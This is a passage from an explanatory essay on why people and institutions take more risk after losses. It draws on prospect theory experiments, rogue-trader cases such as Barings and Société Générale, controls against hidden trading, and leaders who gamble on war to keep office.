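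Under the new tests, according to the National Law Review, the agencies can call a practice unsafe or unsound only if it departs from accepted standards of prudent banking. The practice must also have materially harmed the bank, be likely to do so if it continues, or pose a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. Examiners can order a bank to fix a problem on a lower standard, if they could reasonably expect the practice to cause material harm. They can still comment on lesser weaknesses, but the bank doesn't have to act on those comments.

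The definition of harm covers asset quality, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, so examiners can still act on several of the early signs that GAO identified. They may find it harder to act on weak management or poor risk controls before these lead to losses. But a large number of findings doesn't guarantee action. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

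The agencies set no numerical thresholds for "likely" or "material", so the rule's effect will depend largely on how examiners apply it. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, but in February 2026 it began reviewing its outstanding findings and said it would close or downgrade those that didn't fit its revised approach.

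## Risk-taking after losses

Early closure removes a bank owner's reason to gamble, but it would do little to stop someone who gambles because of how a loss feels. People often take more risk after losing money, even when nobody rewards them for breaking even and they bear any further loss themselves. Psychologists explain this with a reference point, the level against which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. An observer could easily mistake such a person for a probability maximizer, because both accept bad bets when they are below a certain level.

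### Prospect theory

In *Prospect theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky argued that expected utility theory describes people's choices badly, especially when one option is certain. In one of their questions, 92% of respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 Israeli pounds to a certain loss of 3,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, so they accepted a larger expected loss for a chance of losing nothing. When the same amounts were gains, 80% chose the certain 3,000.

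In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated, for a later version of the theory, that a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. A loss therefore counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain. Because the exponent is below 1, each extra unit gained or lost matters slightly less than the one before. The curve is concave for gains, which makes people cautious, and convex for losses, which makes them willing to gamble.

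A sure loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing both lose 50 on average. Before the loss multiplier, the sure loss scores 50^0.88 = 31.3, and the gamble scores half of 100^0.88, which is 28.8. Multiplying by 2.25 gives 70.4 and 64.7, so the gamble feels less bad.

The theory also replaces each probability with a weight. For losses, the weight for a probability p is

p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

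The exponent in the probability weighting function is 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. An 80% chance of a loss counts as about 67%, an even chance as 45%, and a 5% chance as 11%. With the weights included, an even chance of losing 100 feels like a sure loss of about 41. The median person in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment treated it like a sure loss of 42.

Probability weights can matter more than the value curve. In the choice between an 80% chance of losing 4,000 and a sure loss of 3,000, the curve alone slightly favours the sure loss. On these estimates, people prefer the gamble because they treat the 80% chance as if it were smaller. So part of what looks like a wish to avoid finishing below the threshold is a general tendency to underweight large probabilities.

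The same weights make people cautious about unlikely losses, so people below the reference point do not always prefer risk. Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students compare gambles with sure amounts. When a loss had a probability of at least 50%, 87% of choices favoured risk, compared with 10% for equally likely gains. When a loss had a probability of 10% or less, 80% of choices were cautious. The median student treated a 5% chance of losing 100 like a sure loss of 8, and so would have paid more than the expected loss of 5 to insure against it.

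### How well the theory replicates

The students in the 1992 study received $25 whatever they chose, although Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that playing gambles for real money changes the answers little. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. About 94% of the results replicated, generally with smaller effects. This is strong evidence that people answer such questions in the way Kahneman and Tversky reported, but weaker evidence about gambling after a real loss, because the losses in the questions were hypothetical.

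Real losses are hard to study in a laboratory because researchers can't ethically take much of a student's own money, so they usually give participants cash and let them lose part of it. A participant who starts with $80 and loses $50 may feel $50 poorer, or may just see a payment of $30. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* tested which view undergraduates and MBA students took when they faced real incentives. Most of them behaved as if they cared about the net payment. Prospect theory did better when participants had earned the money they stood to lose, but a theory with probability weights and no reference point was the best single description of the data.

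The objection applies to any experiment that creates a loss by wording alone. It is weaker when people have already lost money, as in the studies below.

### The wish to break even

Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson's 1990 experiments tested how an earlier gain or loss changes the next choice. The table shows three of their problems.

| What has just happened | The choice | Share taking the gamble |
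|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | Stop, or an even chance of winning or losing $9 | 70% |
| Lost $30 | Stop, or an even chance of winning or losing $9 | 40% |
| Lost $30 | A sure $10, or a 33% chance of $30 | 60% |

The second result is hard to reconcile with prospect theory. If people added the $9 gamble to the $30 they had already lost, both outcomes would fall on the convex part of the curve, and they should lean towards the gamble, but most refused it. *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* reports more generally that people usually became less willing to take risks after a loss, except when the gamble could win the loss back. Thaler and Johnson called that exception the break-even effect.

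The greater willingness to gamble after a win is called the house money effect, after casino players who treat their winnings as the casino's money. A probability maximizer who was ahead and wanted only to stay ahead would have refused the $9 gamble or been indifferent to it, since losing $9 would still leave $21 of the gain.

The break-even effect resembles a threshold payoff that people impose on themselves, with the threshold at zero. But these problems don't show how much people would pay to reach it, because the gamble costs so little. A 33% chance of $30 is worth $9.90 on average, ten cents less than the sure $10.

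The television game show *Deal or No Deal* provides larger stakes. A contestant owns one of a set of closed briefcases, which together hold a known list of prizes, and opens the others one at a time. Between rounds, a banker offers to buy the contestant's case. Thierry Post, Martijn van den Assem, Guido Baltussen and Thaler (2008) studied 151 contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. Contestants became more willing to reject the banker's offers after opening cases that left their prospects far below what they had expected, and also after unusually good luck.

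One Dutch contestant, Frank, had lost all the large prizes by the end. With only €10 and €10,000 left, he rejected an offer of €6,000 and went home with €10. The gamble was worth €5,005 on average, so he gave up an average of €995 for the chance of a result closer to what he had expected. No outside reward depended on reaching a particular sum, though a contestant may also want to look bold on television. The researchers found similar effects in classroom experiments, where that motive is probably weaker.

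### Futures traders after a losing morning

Professional traders have more practice than game-show contestants and more reason to control such impulses. Coval and Shumway (2005), in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, studied proprietary traders at the Chicago Board of Trade, who trade for profit rather than to carry out customers' orders. According to CFA Institute (2005), the traders dealt in Treasury bond futures and took significantly more risk in the afternoon after a morning loss than after a morning gain.

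The prices indicate whether the extra risk was costly. Traders who had lost money in the morning bought contracts at higher prices, and sold them at lower prices, than those available just before. Those prices then reversed more quickly than the prices set by traders who had gained, and other traders dealt aggressively against the losers. The losing traders therefore probably paid for their extra risk, much as Frank did.

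The study leaves some doubt about how general the behavior is. CFA Institute notes that the study describes its results on price volatility as inconclusive because the data cover too short a period. In a similar setting, Alex Frino and colleagues (2008) found that traders took less risk after losses. The end of the trading day is also an odd reference point, because a trader who only wanted to be richer would have no reason to hurry to recover a morning loss that could be recovered the next morning.

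The last race of the day at a racetrack is another artificial deadline. Betting on longshots, the horses with little chance of winning, rises in that race, and the usual explanation is that people who have lost money want to win it back. The rise in total longshot betting isn't enough to confirm this, because it doesn't show which bettors were behind. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2015), in *Are Longshots Only for Losers?*, pointed out that earlier accounts had assumed the explanation was true, and designed three laboratory experiments to test it.

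### Paper losses and realized losses

Studies conflict on whether people take more or less risk after losses. *The Realization Effect* (Imas, 2016) proposed that it depends on whether the loss is final. Imas found that people took more risk after a paper loss, which they could still recover before settling up, and less after a realized loss, where the money had changed hands.

The explanation relies on mental accounting, the habit of sorting money into separate accounts by its source or purpose. While an account is open, a person compares the next outcome with the starting balance, so a win that erases the loss is especially attractive. Paying the loss closes the account and resets the reference point.

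The 1992 estimates illustrate the difference. Suppose a person has lost 100 and can make one even bet of 100. If the account is still open, stopping means a loss of 100, which scores 57.5 before the loss multiplier. Betting leads to either zero or a loss of 200, and the average score is 53.0, which is a smaller loss, so the person bets. If the account is closed, the same bet offers a new gain or loss of 100. The loss counts 2.25 times as much as the gain, so the person refuses.

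*Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020) repeated Imas's main experiment with 203 people. Each participant received an envelope containing €8 and could bet up to €2 in each of four rounds. In each round, one of the six numbers on a die paid seven times the stake, and the other five lost it. After the third round, half the participants settled up, with losers taking money out of the envelope and handing it back. The others only saw their results on a screen.

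The table shows the change in the average bet from the third round to the fourth among people who lost their first three bets. The amounts are in dollars for Imas's study and euros for the replication.

| | After a paper loss | After a realized loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imas | +0.23 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
| Merkle and colleagues | +0.04 | −0.12 | 0.16 |

The replication found less than half the original effect, and the difference was not statistically significant. It supports the finding that people take less risk after settling their losses, but not the finding that they take more risk after paper losses. Pooling the two studies gives a difference of 0.24, which is significant.

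Even Imas's larger effect doesn't show that people will give up expected earnings to take more risk. The bet returned about €1.17 on average per euro staked, so betting more raised a participant's expected earnings. The losers also didn't need to bet more to break even. In the replication, those in the paper group had lost about €2.67 on average over three rounds. A winning bet brought a profit of six times the stake, so 45 cents was enough to recover that loss. They had bet 78 cents in the third round, so an agent interested only in breaking even could have cut its stake.

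Merkle and colleagues found no realization effect in two versions that changed the shape of the bet, with 304 participants in total. Half the bets won and paid 2.33 times the stake in the first version, while five in six won and paid 1.4 times the stake in the second. Like the second version, Nielsen's *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (2019) used bets that usually win a little and occasionally lose a lot. Participants took more risk after gains and less after losses, and realization made little difference.

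Whether participants could still recover their losses may explain part of this. In the version with even odds, the largest possible profit in the last round was €2.66. Participants with a paper loss bigger than that cut their bets by €0.38 on average, while those who could still break even raised them by €0.11. This fits the break-even effect, but only 22 people had paper losses in that version, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

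There is some evidence from real investments too. *Fully Closed Individual Responses to Realized Gains and Losses* studied mutual fund liquidations, which force investors to cash out. Investors treated the proceeds differently after a gain than after a loss, and neither taxes nor rebalancing explains the difference.

### When losses make people rigid

Other researchers expect trouble to narrow what people do. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed threat rigidity in 1981, drawing on earlier studies of individuals, groups and organizations. They argued that under threat, people take in less information, leaders centralize control, and everyone falls back on familiar routines. These responses can help against a familiar threat, but do harm if conditions have changed and the old routines no longer work.

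Threat rigidity predicts that a struggling company will try fewer new things rather than search for long shots. But sticking to a routine isn't always the low-risk choice. A shop that keeps its usual stock while its customers leave may be heading for bankruptcy without ever deciding to gamble. Whether a researcher would call the shop cautious or reckless depends on whether they measure risk by how much a firm changes or by its chance of failing.

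James March and Zur Shapira's 1992 model offers a way to reconcile the two patterns. In the model, a decision maker focuses sometimes on an aspiration level and sometimes on survival, which means not running out of resources. Managers of a firm with 30 in cash and a target of 100 will prefer large bets when they focus on the target and small ones when they focus on running out of cash. Risk-taking can therefore rise as a firm falls below its target and then drop as it nears ruin.

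Aretz and colleagues' hurricane study found a similar pattern among distressed firms, but lenders' control explains it at least as well. A purely strategic agent could also behave this way, because survival is a second threshold, and an agent above one threshold and below another has reasons for both caution and boldness. March and Shapira add that behavior could change when managers' attention shifts, even if their finances and rewards stay the same.

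### Hungry animals

Some researchers trace loss-chasing to evolution, arguing that natural selection favoured animals that took risks when they were short of food. But Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed three decades of work in 2013 and concluded that experiments had given little support to the idea that animals behave this way.

The analogy with people is also loose, because a student who has lost $30 is not close to starving. Closing a mental account would not help a hungry bird, so the explanation would need something more to cover the realization effect.

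### Separating psychology from incentive

Researchers can tell a wish to undo a loss from a strategic response by changing one circumstance at a time.

Removing the outside reward for reaching a threshold can remove the reason to take risks, but some people still take them to recover a loss. A hockey coach who is a goal down has no reason to pull the goalkeeper if the league gives no points for the game. Yet most of Thaler and Johnson's participants chose the bet that could return them to zero, even though they gained nothing extra by getting there. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan found no shift in risk at funds without performance pay, which suggests that incentives mattered more than feelings among fund managers.

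On the 1992 curve, a person who has just lost 100 will accept a double-or-nothing bet if the chance of winning is above about 46%, or about 36% with the probability weights included. Such a person would bet on red at roulette. An agent that cares only about getting back to zero and has one bet left would accept any chance of winning, even 1%.

A small bet at unfavorable odds becomes less appealing as a person's losses grow. Ignoring probability weighting, someone who has lost 10 and can stake only 10 would accept an even-money bet with a 46% chance of winning, but someone who has lost 100 would need a chance of nearly 50%. An agent maximizing its chance of reaching the threshold would instead increase its stakes when it had many bets left and a long way to go.

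This test is harder to interpret in practice, because Thaler and Johnson's participants also cared about getting all their money back. A person with a strong enough wish to break even would behave like a probability maximizer whose threshold is the starting balance. A researcher can tell these two motives apart only by setting the outside target at a different level from that balance. Suppose a trader starts the year with 100, has 90 now, and earns a bonus at 120. A bet that could bring the balance to 100 but no higher would appeal to a trader who wants to erase the loss, but it would help one who wants the bonus only if there were time for another bet.

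Realizing the loss is the sharpest test, provided that it doesn't change the person's outside rewards. A fund manager who sells a losing share at the market price has the same return for the year as before, and is just as far from the benchmark. If the manager then becomes more careful, the incentive to reach the benchmark can't be the reason. The test fails for a bank whose regulatory capital counts losses only on bonds it has sold, since selling brings the bank closer to the minimum that regulators enforce. It also fails for a trader hiding a loss, because settling up would reveal it.

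## Traders who hide losses and double their bets

A trader who stops betting and admits a hidden loss can expect to lose the job and perhaps go to prison, so the trader has a reason to keep betting regardless of how the loss feels. The threshold is winning back the whole loss before somebody checks the books, which would keep the trader safe. Someone who already expects dismissal and prosecution over a loss of 10 million has little more to fear from a loss of 100 million, and the bank pays the difference.

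### Ten doublings

Suppose a trader has hidden a loss of 1 million and can make bets that are equally likely to win or lose the stake. The trader bets 1 million. If that bet loses, the hidden loss is 2 million, so the trader bets 2 million, then 4 million if that also loses, and so on. A single win at any point brings the loss back to zero.

With ten bets available, the trader recovers the loss unless all ten fail, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. In that case the bets lose 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 million, on top of the original million.

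Doubling the bet after each loss is bold play, repeated until it works or the money runs out. Each time, the trader stakes just enough to reach the target. If the first stake is 1 million and the bank can lose 1,023 million before it runs out of money, the tenth stake of 512 million is also all the money left.

The average gain is (1,023/1,024) × 1 − (1/1,024) × 1,023 = 0. Every even bet averages zero at any size, so basing the size on earlier results can't produce a profit on average. If each bet won only 49% of the time, the trader would fail about once in 840 attempts and lose an average of 0.22 million per attempt.

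A trader who starts again after each recovery is more likely than not to fail within 710 rounds. Brown and Steenbeek point out in *Doubling* that the steady, low-volatility returns before then look like skill, so the bank may let the trader take larger positions until the eventual failure threatens the whole firm.

### Nick Leeson and Barings

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank. His authorised job was to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which carried little risk. He also controlled the back office, which recorded and settled the trades. In July 1992, days after the business began trading, he opened an account numbered 88888, supposedly for correcting errors, and had the software changed to omit it from most reports.

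Leeson used the account to hide bets on the direction of Japanese markets. In 1993, when he was £6 million down, he increased his position until a rising market erased the loss in July. According to his memoir, which Brown and Steenbeek quote, he was using the account again the next Monday.

Nick Leeson never made money overall. The Independent, citing the Bank of England's inquiry, puts his losses at £21 million in 1993, £93 million in the first half of 1994, £92 million in the second half, and £619 million in the first two months of 1995. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the inquiry, puts the total at £827 million by 27 February 1995, or £927 million including the cost of closing his positions. Barings' recorded capital was about £350 million.

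Leeson needed cash for margin, the deposits an exchange requires from traders to keep such positions open. He entered fictitious trades at the end of the day and reversed them the next morning, which made his positions look smaller. He also sold options, which brought in money at once but could cost far more later. Japanese shares fell after the Kobe earthquake of 17 January 1995, and he kept buying. By the end he held 49% of the outstanding Nikkei share-index futures due in March.

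In early February he had briefly won back everything he had lost since New Year, but he still had more than £200 million of older losses to hide, and he didn't close his positions. A trader who wanted only to undo the latest loss could have stopped there.

Brown and Steenbeek tested whether Leeson's trading fitted a doubling strategy. They first looked at total trading volume in Singapore, because a large trader who doubles will buy more after losing but not after winning. From November 1994 to the collapse, each percentage point by which prices moved against Leeson's bets added about 4,400 Nikkei contracts to the next day's volume, on a base of about 26,000. Volume didn't rise significantly after gains. The pattern was absent from July to October 1994 and weaker after he left. They found nothing similar in government bond futures, where he was also betting heavily.

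Total volume doesn't show who was responsible, so the study also used Leeson's own daily positions from 26 January 1995. His positions grew as his losses grew, and he made modest sales only when he was ahead. The sales are better evidence than the growth, because anyone who buys steadily in a falling market will have a growing position and growing losses. The data cover only a month and show that he bet more after losing, but not that he doubled exactly. Leeson also claimed that he bought to push prices up. That may have been part of his motive, but Singapore prices averaged less than one index point above Osaka's, on an index above 17,000.

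### Rusnak, Kerviel and Adoboli

| Trader | Bank | Hiding began | Bank found out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Leeson | Barings | July 1992 | February 1995 | £927 million |
| John Rusnak | Allfirst, owned by Allied Irish Banks | about 1997 | early 2002 | $691 million |
| Jérôme Kerviel | Société Générale | 2005 | January 2008 | €4.9 billion |
| Kweku Adoboli | UBS | December 2008 | September 2011 | $2.3 billion |

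Rusnak, a currency trader in Baltimore, most resembles Leeson. He began hiding losses after bad bets on the yen. *Rusnak's fraudulent trading strategy revealed* describes how he entered pairs of fake options, one bought and one sold, with the same currency and exercise price. The pairs appeared to cost the bank nothing overall, but they made his losing bets look balanced.

Kerviel's case fits the story of a hidden loss much less well. According to Société Générale's own inspection report, *Mission Green* (2008), he bet €28 billion on falling share indices by June 2007 and €30 billion by October, and ended the year with a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. In January 2008 he built a €49 billion bet on rising indices, when his whole desk's risk limit was €125 million. Closing it lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion net of that profit.

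The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's regulator at the time, fined UBS £29.7 million over Adoboli's trading. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) dates his first concealed trades to December 2008, on a much smaller scale than in his last few months. His desk's overnight limit was $50 million. The trial judge, in *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith* (2012), found that Adoboli at one stage exposed the bank to losses of $11.8 billion and then took "larger and larger positions in a desperate attempt to recoup those losses".

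Both Kerviel and Adoboli claimed their managers knew. Adoboli told the jury that his managers encouraged him to take risks, according to the BBC's *Kweku Adoboli jailed for fraud over £1.4bn UBS loss*. Société Générale's inspectors concluded that Kerviel's superiors knew neither his methods nor the size of his positions. But the journalist Martine Orange reported that the police officer who led the investigation later came to believe that they did know, and said that nobody had independently verified the bank's losses. If managers tolerate a trader's bets as long as they make money, discovery alone does the trader no harm, and he only has to avoid a loss.

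### Fear, bonuses and the wish to break even

Bonuses and reputation best explain how these frauds began. Société Générale's inspectors calculated that Kerviel's legitimate trading on the bank's own account earned about €3 million in 2007. He declared €25 million, which would have raised his bonus. Leeson moved losses into account 88888 so that his official accounts showed profits, which made him a star. The judge accepted, however, that Adoboli started mainly to maximize the bank's profits and that his bonus was secondary.

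The prospect of a bonus doesn't explain the size of Kerviel's later bets. His hidden profit was far too large to declare, so he couldn't have earned a bonus on most of it.

Fear of punishment explains why a trader already in trouble would raise the stakes, because the penalty rises slowly with the loss. Keith gave Adoboli four years for the early period of trading, which caused no provable loss, and seven for the later period, which cost $2.25 billion. The sentences ran at the same time, so the later period added three years to his sentence.

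But a trader driven only by fear would stop once he had recovered his losses. Leeson reached that point in July 1993 and started again within days. Kerviel had closed his big bets by the end of November 2007 and was well ahead, yet he began a larger one in January. He still had a profit to explain, but a €49 billion bet was unlikely to help him do that.

A trader who wants to break even would be expected to raise his bets just as one who fears being caught would. A hidden loss is still a paper loss, and Imas found that people took more risk after paper losses, though the replication didn't confirm that part. Leeson wrote that he was determined to win the money back, but memoirs by convicted traders are weak evidence about motives, and The Independent reported that the official inquiry could not establish his motive. HuffPost (2012) reported that Adoboli lost more than £100,000 of his own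 money on gambling. He had no bonus to earn from those bets and no employer's loss to hide, which suggests a taste for risk that has little to do with his job.

Most plausibly, ambition usually starts the hidden trading, and fear and the wish to break even then make it grow. These cases can't distinguish the effects of fear from those of the wish to break even, because both push the trader to get losses back to zero. The Chicago futures traders who took more risk after a losing morning show that the wish to recover can increase risk-taking even when there is no fraud to hide, although their extra bets were far too small to sink a bank.

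### Traders who recovered

All of these cases came to light because the bets failed. If 1,024 traders each hid a loss of 1 million and doubled up to ten times at even odds, on average 1,023 would recover and their losses would never be discovered. The remaining trader would lose more than a billion. Someone who studied only that trader would wrongly conclude that doubling nearly always ends in ruin.

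Some of these missing successes appear in the known cases. If Leeson had stopped in July 1993, he would probably have kept his reputation as a gifted trader. Adoboli hid trades for more than two years before his huge losses in 2011.

Selection also leaves out traders who lost money and behaved differently. Some confess at once, and others hide a loss and wait without betting more. Small frauds may end in a quiet dismissal. So the famous cases show that concealment can lead to enormous bets, but not how often it does, or whether a typical trader with a hidden loss would gamble.

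### Shortening the time a loss can stay hidden

If somebody checks the books after every third bet, the doubling trader recovers in 7 of 8 cases and otherwise adds 7 million to the loss. Discovery becomes much more common, but the largest possible loss falls from more than a billion to 8 million. The average result of the bets is still zero, but a bank can survive many losses of 8 million. Brown and Steenbeek cite the Singapore government's inspectors, who estimated that the final loss would have been about a quarter as large if Leeson had been stopped at the end of January 1995, a month earlier than he was.

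The most basic control is to separate the people who trade from those who record and settle the trades. Leeson did both jobs, while Rusnak, Kerviel and Adoboli only traded and relied on staff who accepted their explanations. At UBS, the operations staff saw their job as helping traders clear up discrepancies. At Société Générale, monitors raised 93 alerts about Kerviel's trades, according to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*.

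Confirming every trade with the other party on the day it was made would probably have shortened these frauds more than any other control, because an invented trade has no other party. Kerviel entered fictitious trades with distant start dates, which by market custom nobody confirmed until a few days before they took effect. He cancelled each one before it was due to be confirmed and replaced it with another. A daily review of cancelled and amended trades would have exposed the pattern, but his bank had no such check. UBS had one, but its report on futures trades didn't work until 26 August 2011, and then it went only to the traders.

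Cash is harder to fake than trading results. Shortly before its collapse, Barings had sent its Singapore business twice the group's capital, and nobody in London had set a limit. Kerviel's main account at Société Générale showed a cash surplus of €1.3 billion around New Year 2008, and the bank's inspectors concluded that a closer look at cash flows might have revealed the fraud.

Managers can also investigate profits as carefully as losses. Barings accepted huge profits from a business that was supposed to be almost riskless. Revenue on Adoboli's desk rose from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011, and his managers didn't ask why. Compulsory holidays help too, because somebody else has to run the trader's book. Kerviel's manager asked him four times about his reluctance to take leave and accepted his excuses.

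Checking losses often isn't enough if a trader can make a single bet between checks that will probably win a little but could lose a lot, as Leeson could by selling options. A bank therefore needs to measure positions as well as results, including the gross size of trades that appear to cancel out.

UBS reviewed its own defences in July 2008, after Kerviel's losses, and the reviewers suggested a closer look at controls in the part of the business where Adoboli worked. In a follow-up in December 2010, when Adoboli had been hiding trades for two years, UBS decided that this wasn't necessary because internal auditors had recently covered the desk.

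## Leaders who risk war to stay in office

A leader who is losing a war may have a reason like Leeson's to keep taking risks, though the leader can't hide the losses as he did. Peace would make the bad result final, and voters, generals or rivals would then judge the leader by it. Fighting on keeps some chance of victory, while most of the harm falls on soldiers and taxpayers.

*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) gave this argument its standard form, using economists' phrase for risk-taking by insolvent banks. In the paper's model, a leader knows much more than the citizens about whether a war is wise. The citizens can't distinguish a sensible war that went badly from a reckless one, so they have to decide whether to keep the leader based on the war's result.

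Removing leaders who lose wars discourages reckless leaders from starting them, but citizens sometimes remove a leader who made the best possible decision and was unlucky. The threat of removal also gives a leader whose war is going badly a reason to keep fighting when well-informed citizens would want to stop, because stopping would mean losing office.

The same reasoning can explain why a leader starts a war. A leader who already expects to lose office has little more to lose from defeat, and victory might keep them in office. Political scientists call this truncated punishment, because a leader can lose office only once, however badly the war goes.

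### When fighting on pays

Suppose holding office is worth 1 to a leader and losing it is worth 0. The leader has a 0.1 chance of staying in office by settling and a 0.3 chance by fighting on, because the army might still win. A leader who cares only about office will fight on, however much the war harms the country.

Suppose that a leader who fights on and loses also suffers a penalty x, such as prison, while one who settles and loses office is not punished. Fighting on is worth 0.3 − 0.7x and settling is still worth 0.1, so fighting on is the better choice only if x is below 2/7, or about 0.29.

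If the penalty follows any loss of office, settling is worth 0.1 − 0.9x. Fighting on is worth 0.2 + 0.2x more, so it is the better choice however large the penalty is. The table shows the value of each choice when x is 0.5.

| When the penalty applies | Settle | Fight on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.10 | 0.30 | fight |
| Only after defeat in battle | 0.10 | −0.05 | settle |
| After any loss of office | −0.35 | −0.05 | fight |

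Severe punishment can either prevent a gamble or encourage it. It deters only if the leader can escape it by making peace.

### Exile, prison and death

Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, collected data on what happens to leaders after they lose office, covering 2,130 leaders of 164 countries from 1919 to 2003. Goemans calls a removal regular if the leader left under the country's rules, for example by losing an election or retiring. In irregular removals, force or the threat of it usually drove the leader out, as in a coup, a revolt or a foreign invasion.

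Within a year of a regular removal, about 8% of leaders had gone into exile or prison or had died as punishment. After an irregular removal, the figure was 80%, with 41% in exile, 22% in prison and 18% killed.

These figures can replace the fixed penalty in the example. Let D be the harm of such a punishment to the leader, in the same units as the value of office. If the leader would face regular removal after settling and irregular removal after a defeat, fighting on is better only if D is below about 0.41. Most people would probably rate exile, prison or death as worse than that, so this leader should settle. A leader who expects a coup after a settlement or a defeat should fight on regardless of D.

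Goemans used this logic in an earlier book, *War and Punishment* (2000), to explain why the German and Russian governments kept fighting the First World War after they realized they were losing.

### What conflict does to a leader's chances

Goemans also estimated that defeat in a war sharply raised a leader's risk of irregular removal but had no clear effect on the risk of regular removal. For leaders of regimes between democracy and autocracy who had come to power irregularly, the chance of irregular removal within five years was 33% if they stayed at peace and 62% if they started a war in their first year and lost it.

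Even if victory or a draw removed the danger completely, such a leader would need at least a 47% chance of avoiding defeat for war to reduce the overall risk. A war that the country will probably lose is therefore a bad bet for most of these leaders.

Crises that stop short of war look more attractive. In countries changing from one type of regime to another, a leader who had taken power irregularly and stayed at peace faced a 27% chance of irregular removal within three years. For those who started a crisis, the chance was about 12% after a win, 14% after a draw and 30% after a loss. If the three results were equally likely, the average risk would be about 19%. But leaders choose which crises to start, and those who start them may have been safer to begin with.

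Goemans concludes that these findings refute Downs and Rocke's assumption that defeat leaves a leader no worse off. That seems right for the average leader considering starting a war, but it is less convincing for one already losing a war, because a settlement on bad terms may also look like defeat, and the figures don't compare settling early with losing later.

Conflict can also protect a leader in ways that don't depend on winning. In 1978 Uganda's ruler, Idi Amin, crushed a revolt in his army, and survivors fled across the border into Tanzania. Amin sent soldiers after them, which started a war. Contemporaries agreed that his main aim was to deal with the threat from his own forces. Tanzanian troops drove him from power the following year. A leader can likewise send potential plotters to the front, where they are too busy to organize a coup.

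### War with no secrets

In Downs and Rocke's model, leaders gamble because citizens know too little. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that a leader may gamble even if everyone knows the likely result of the war. Each of the leader's n supporters decides whether to back the leader after seeing the result, and the leader stays if more than half do. If each does so with probability s, the leader's chance of staying is approximately

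Φ(√n × (s − 1/2)).

The leader again cares only about keeping office, but the threshold is a majority of supporters rather than a fixed result in the war. Because the supporters' reaction is partly random, the leader's chance of keeping office rises along an S-shaped curve as the result improves, instead of jumping at a single point. Leaders with poor prospects therefore seek risk, and those with good prospects avoid it.

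Suppose there are 200 supporters, and s equals the share of the disputed territory that the country wins. A settlement that gives the country 40% leaves the leader with about an 8% chance of staying in office. A risky strategy that wins 61.5% of the territory about 65% of the time, and nothing otherwise, also averages 40% but raises the leader's chance of staying to about 62%.

The enemy could prevent the gamble by offering better terms, but its own leader might lose too much support by doing so. Suppose the war is heading for an 80–20 split, and the losing leader needs two thirds of the territory to have an even chance of staying in office. Under Goemans and Fey's formula, the losing leader's best gamble gives about a 23% chance of staying. A settlement that offered the same chance would have to give the loser about 60% of the territory, leaving the winning leader with less than a 9% chance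 of staying. Refusing to settle and letting the loser gamble gives the winning leader about a 76% chance, so the war continues.

If the losing leader needs only 40% of the territory for an even chance of staying in office, they will accept an offer of about 38%. The winning leader then has a 95% chance of staying after a settlement, compared with about 82% if the loser gambles, so the two make peace. The model therefore predicts that the same military position can lead to war or peace, depending partly on how much each leader's supporters demand.

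### Germany's submarine decision

Goemans and Fey illustrate the model with Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. By then, Germany's leaders expected to lose a long war, and they believed that an "insufficient peace", without new territory or payments from their enemies, would bring down the monarchy. They could have tried to satisfy workers with political reform, but most of the ruling class feared losing their privileges at least as much as losing the war.

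Submarines offered a chance of forcing Britain to negotiate before the United States could send an army, but they also made American entry into the war much more likely. The military leaders knew this. Paul von Hindenburg, who headed the army, summed up a meeting the day before the decision by saying, "We count upon war with America." When the chancellor asked what would happen if the navy's forecast was wrong, the admirals asked him what position he expected to be in by autumn without the submarines.

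British leaders knew about the submarine threat but still demanded terms they expected Germany to refuse. They were confident of eventual victory, and they could reward workers by extending the vote, as Parliament did in 1918. Their hold on office depended less on the exact terms of peace.

The United States declared war in April 1917. Germany lost the following year, and the Kaiser went into exile.

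Goemans and Fey chose this case because it fits the model closely, and they don't present it as a statistical test. The admirals' reply suggests they thought Germany would lose anyway. A leader who cared only about the country could have accepted the same gamble if a moderate defeat seemed nearly as bad for Germany as a total one. The best evidence of a personal motive is that the leaders demanded gains specifically to avoid sharing power at home.

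### Why statistical tests are difficult

Most tests of this theory look for diversionary war, in which a leader in trouble at home starts a conflict abroad. The results are mixed. Goemans reports that James Meernik and Peter Waterman (1996) found no significant link between American presidents' popularity and their use of force, and that Clifton Morgan and Christopher Anderson (1999) found that British governments behaved more aggressively when support for the ruling party was low.

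Other results contradict the simplest version of the theory. Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans found in 2003 that leaders at higher risk of losing office were less likely to start international crises, and in 2004 that victory did not significantly lengthen a leader's time in office. Winston Churchill in 1945 and George H. W. Bush in 1992 both lost elections after winning wars. If victory doesn't reliably save a leader, the gamble is worth less than the theory assumes.

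Alexandre Debs and Goemans argued in 2010 that the important difference is regime type. Democratic leaders' time in office depends less on how a war ends, and they usually live safely afterwards, so concessions are less risky for them. This fits the worked example, where a peaceful retirement makes settling attractive.

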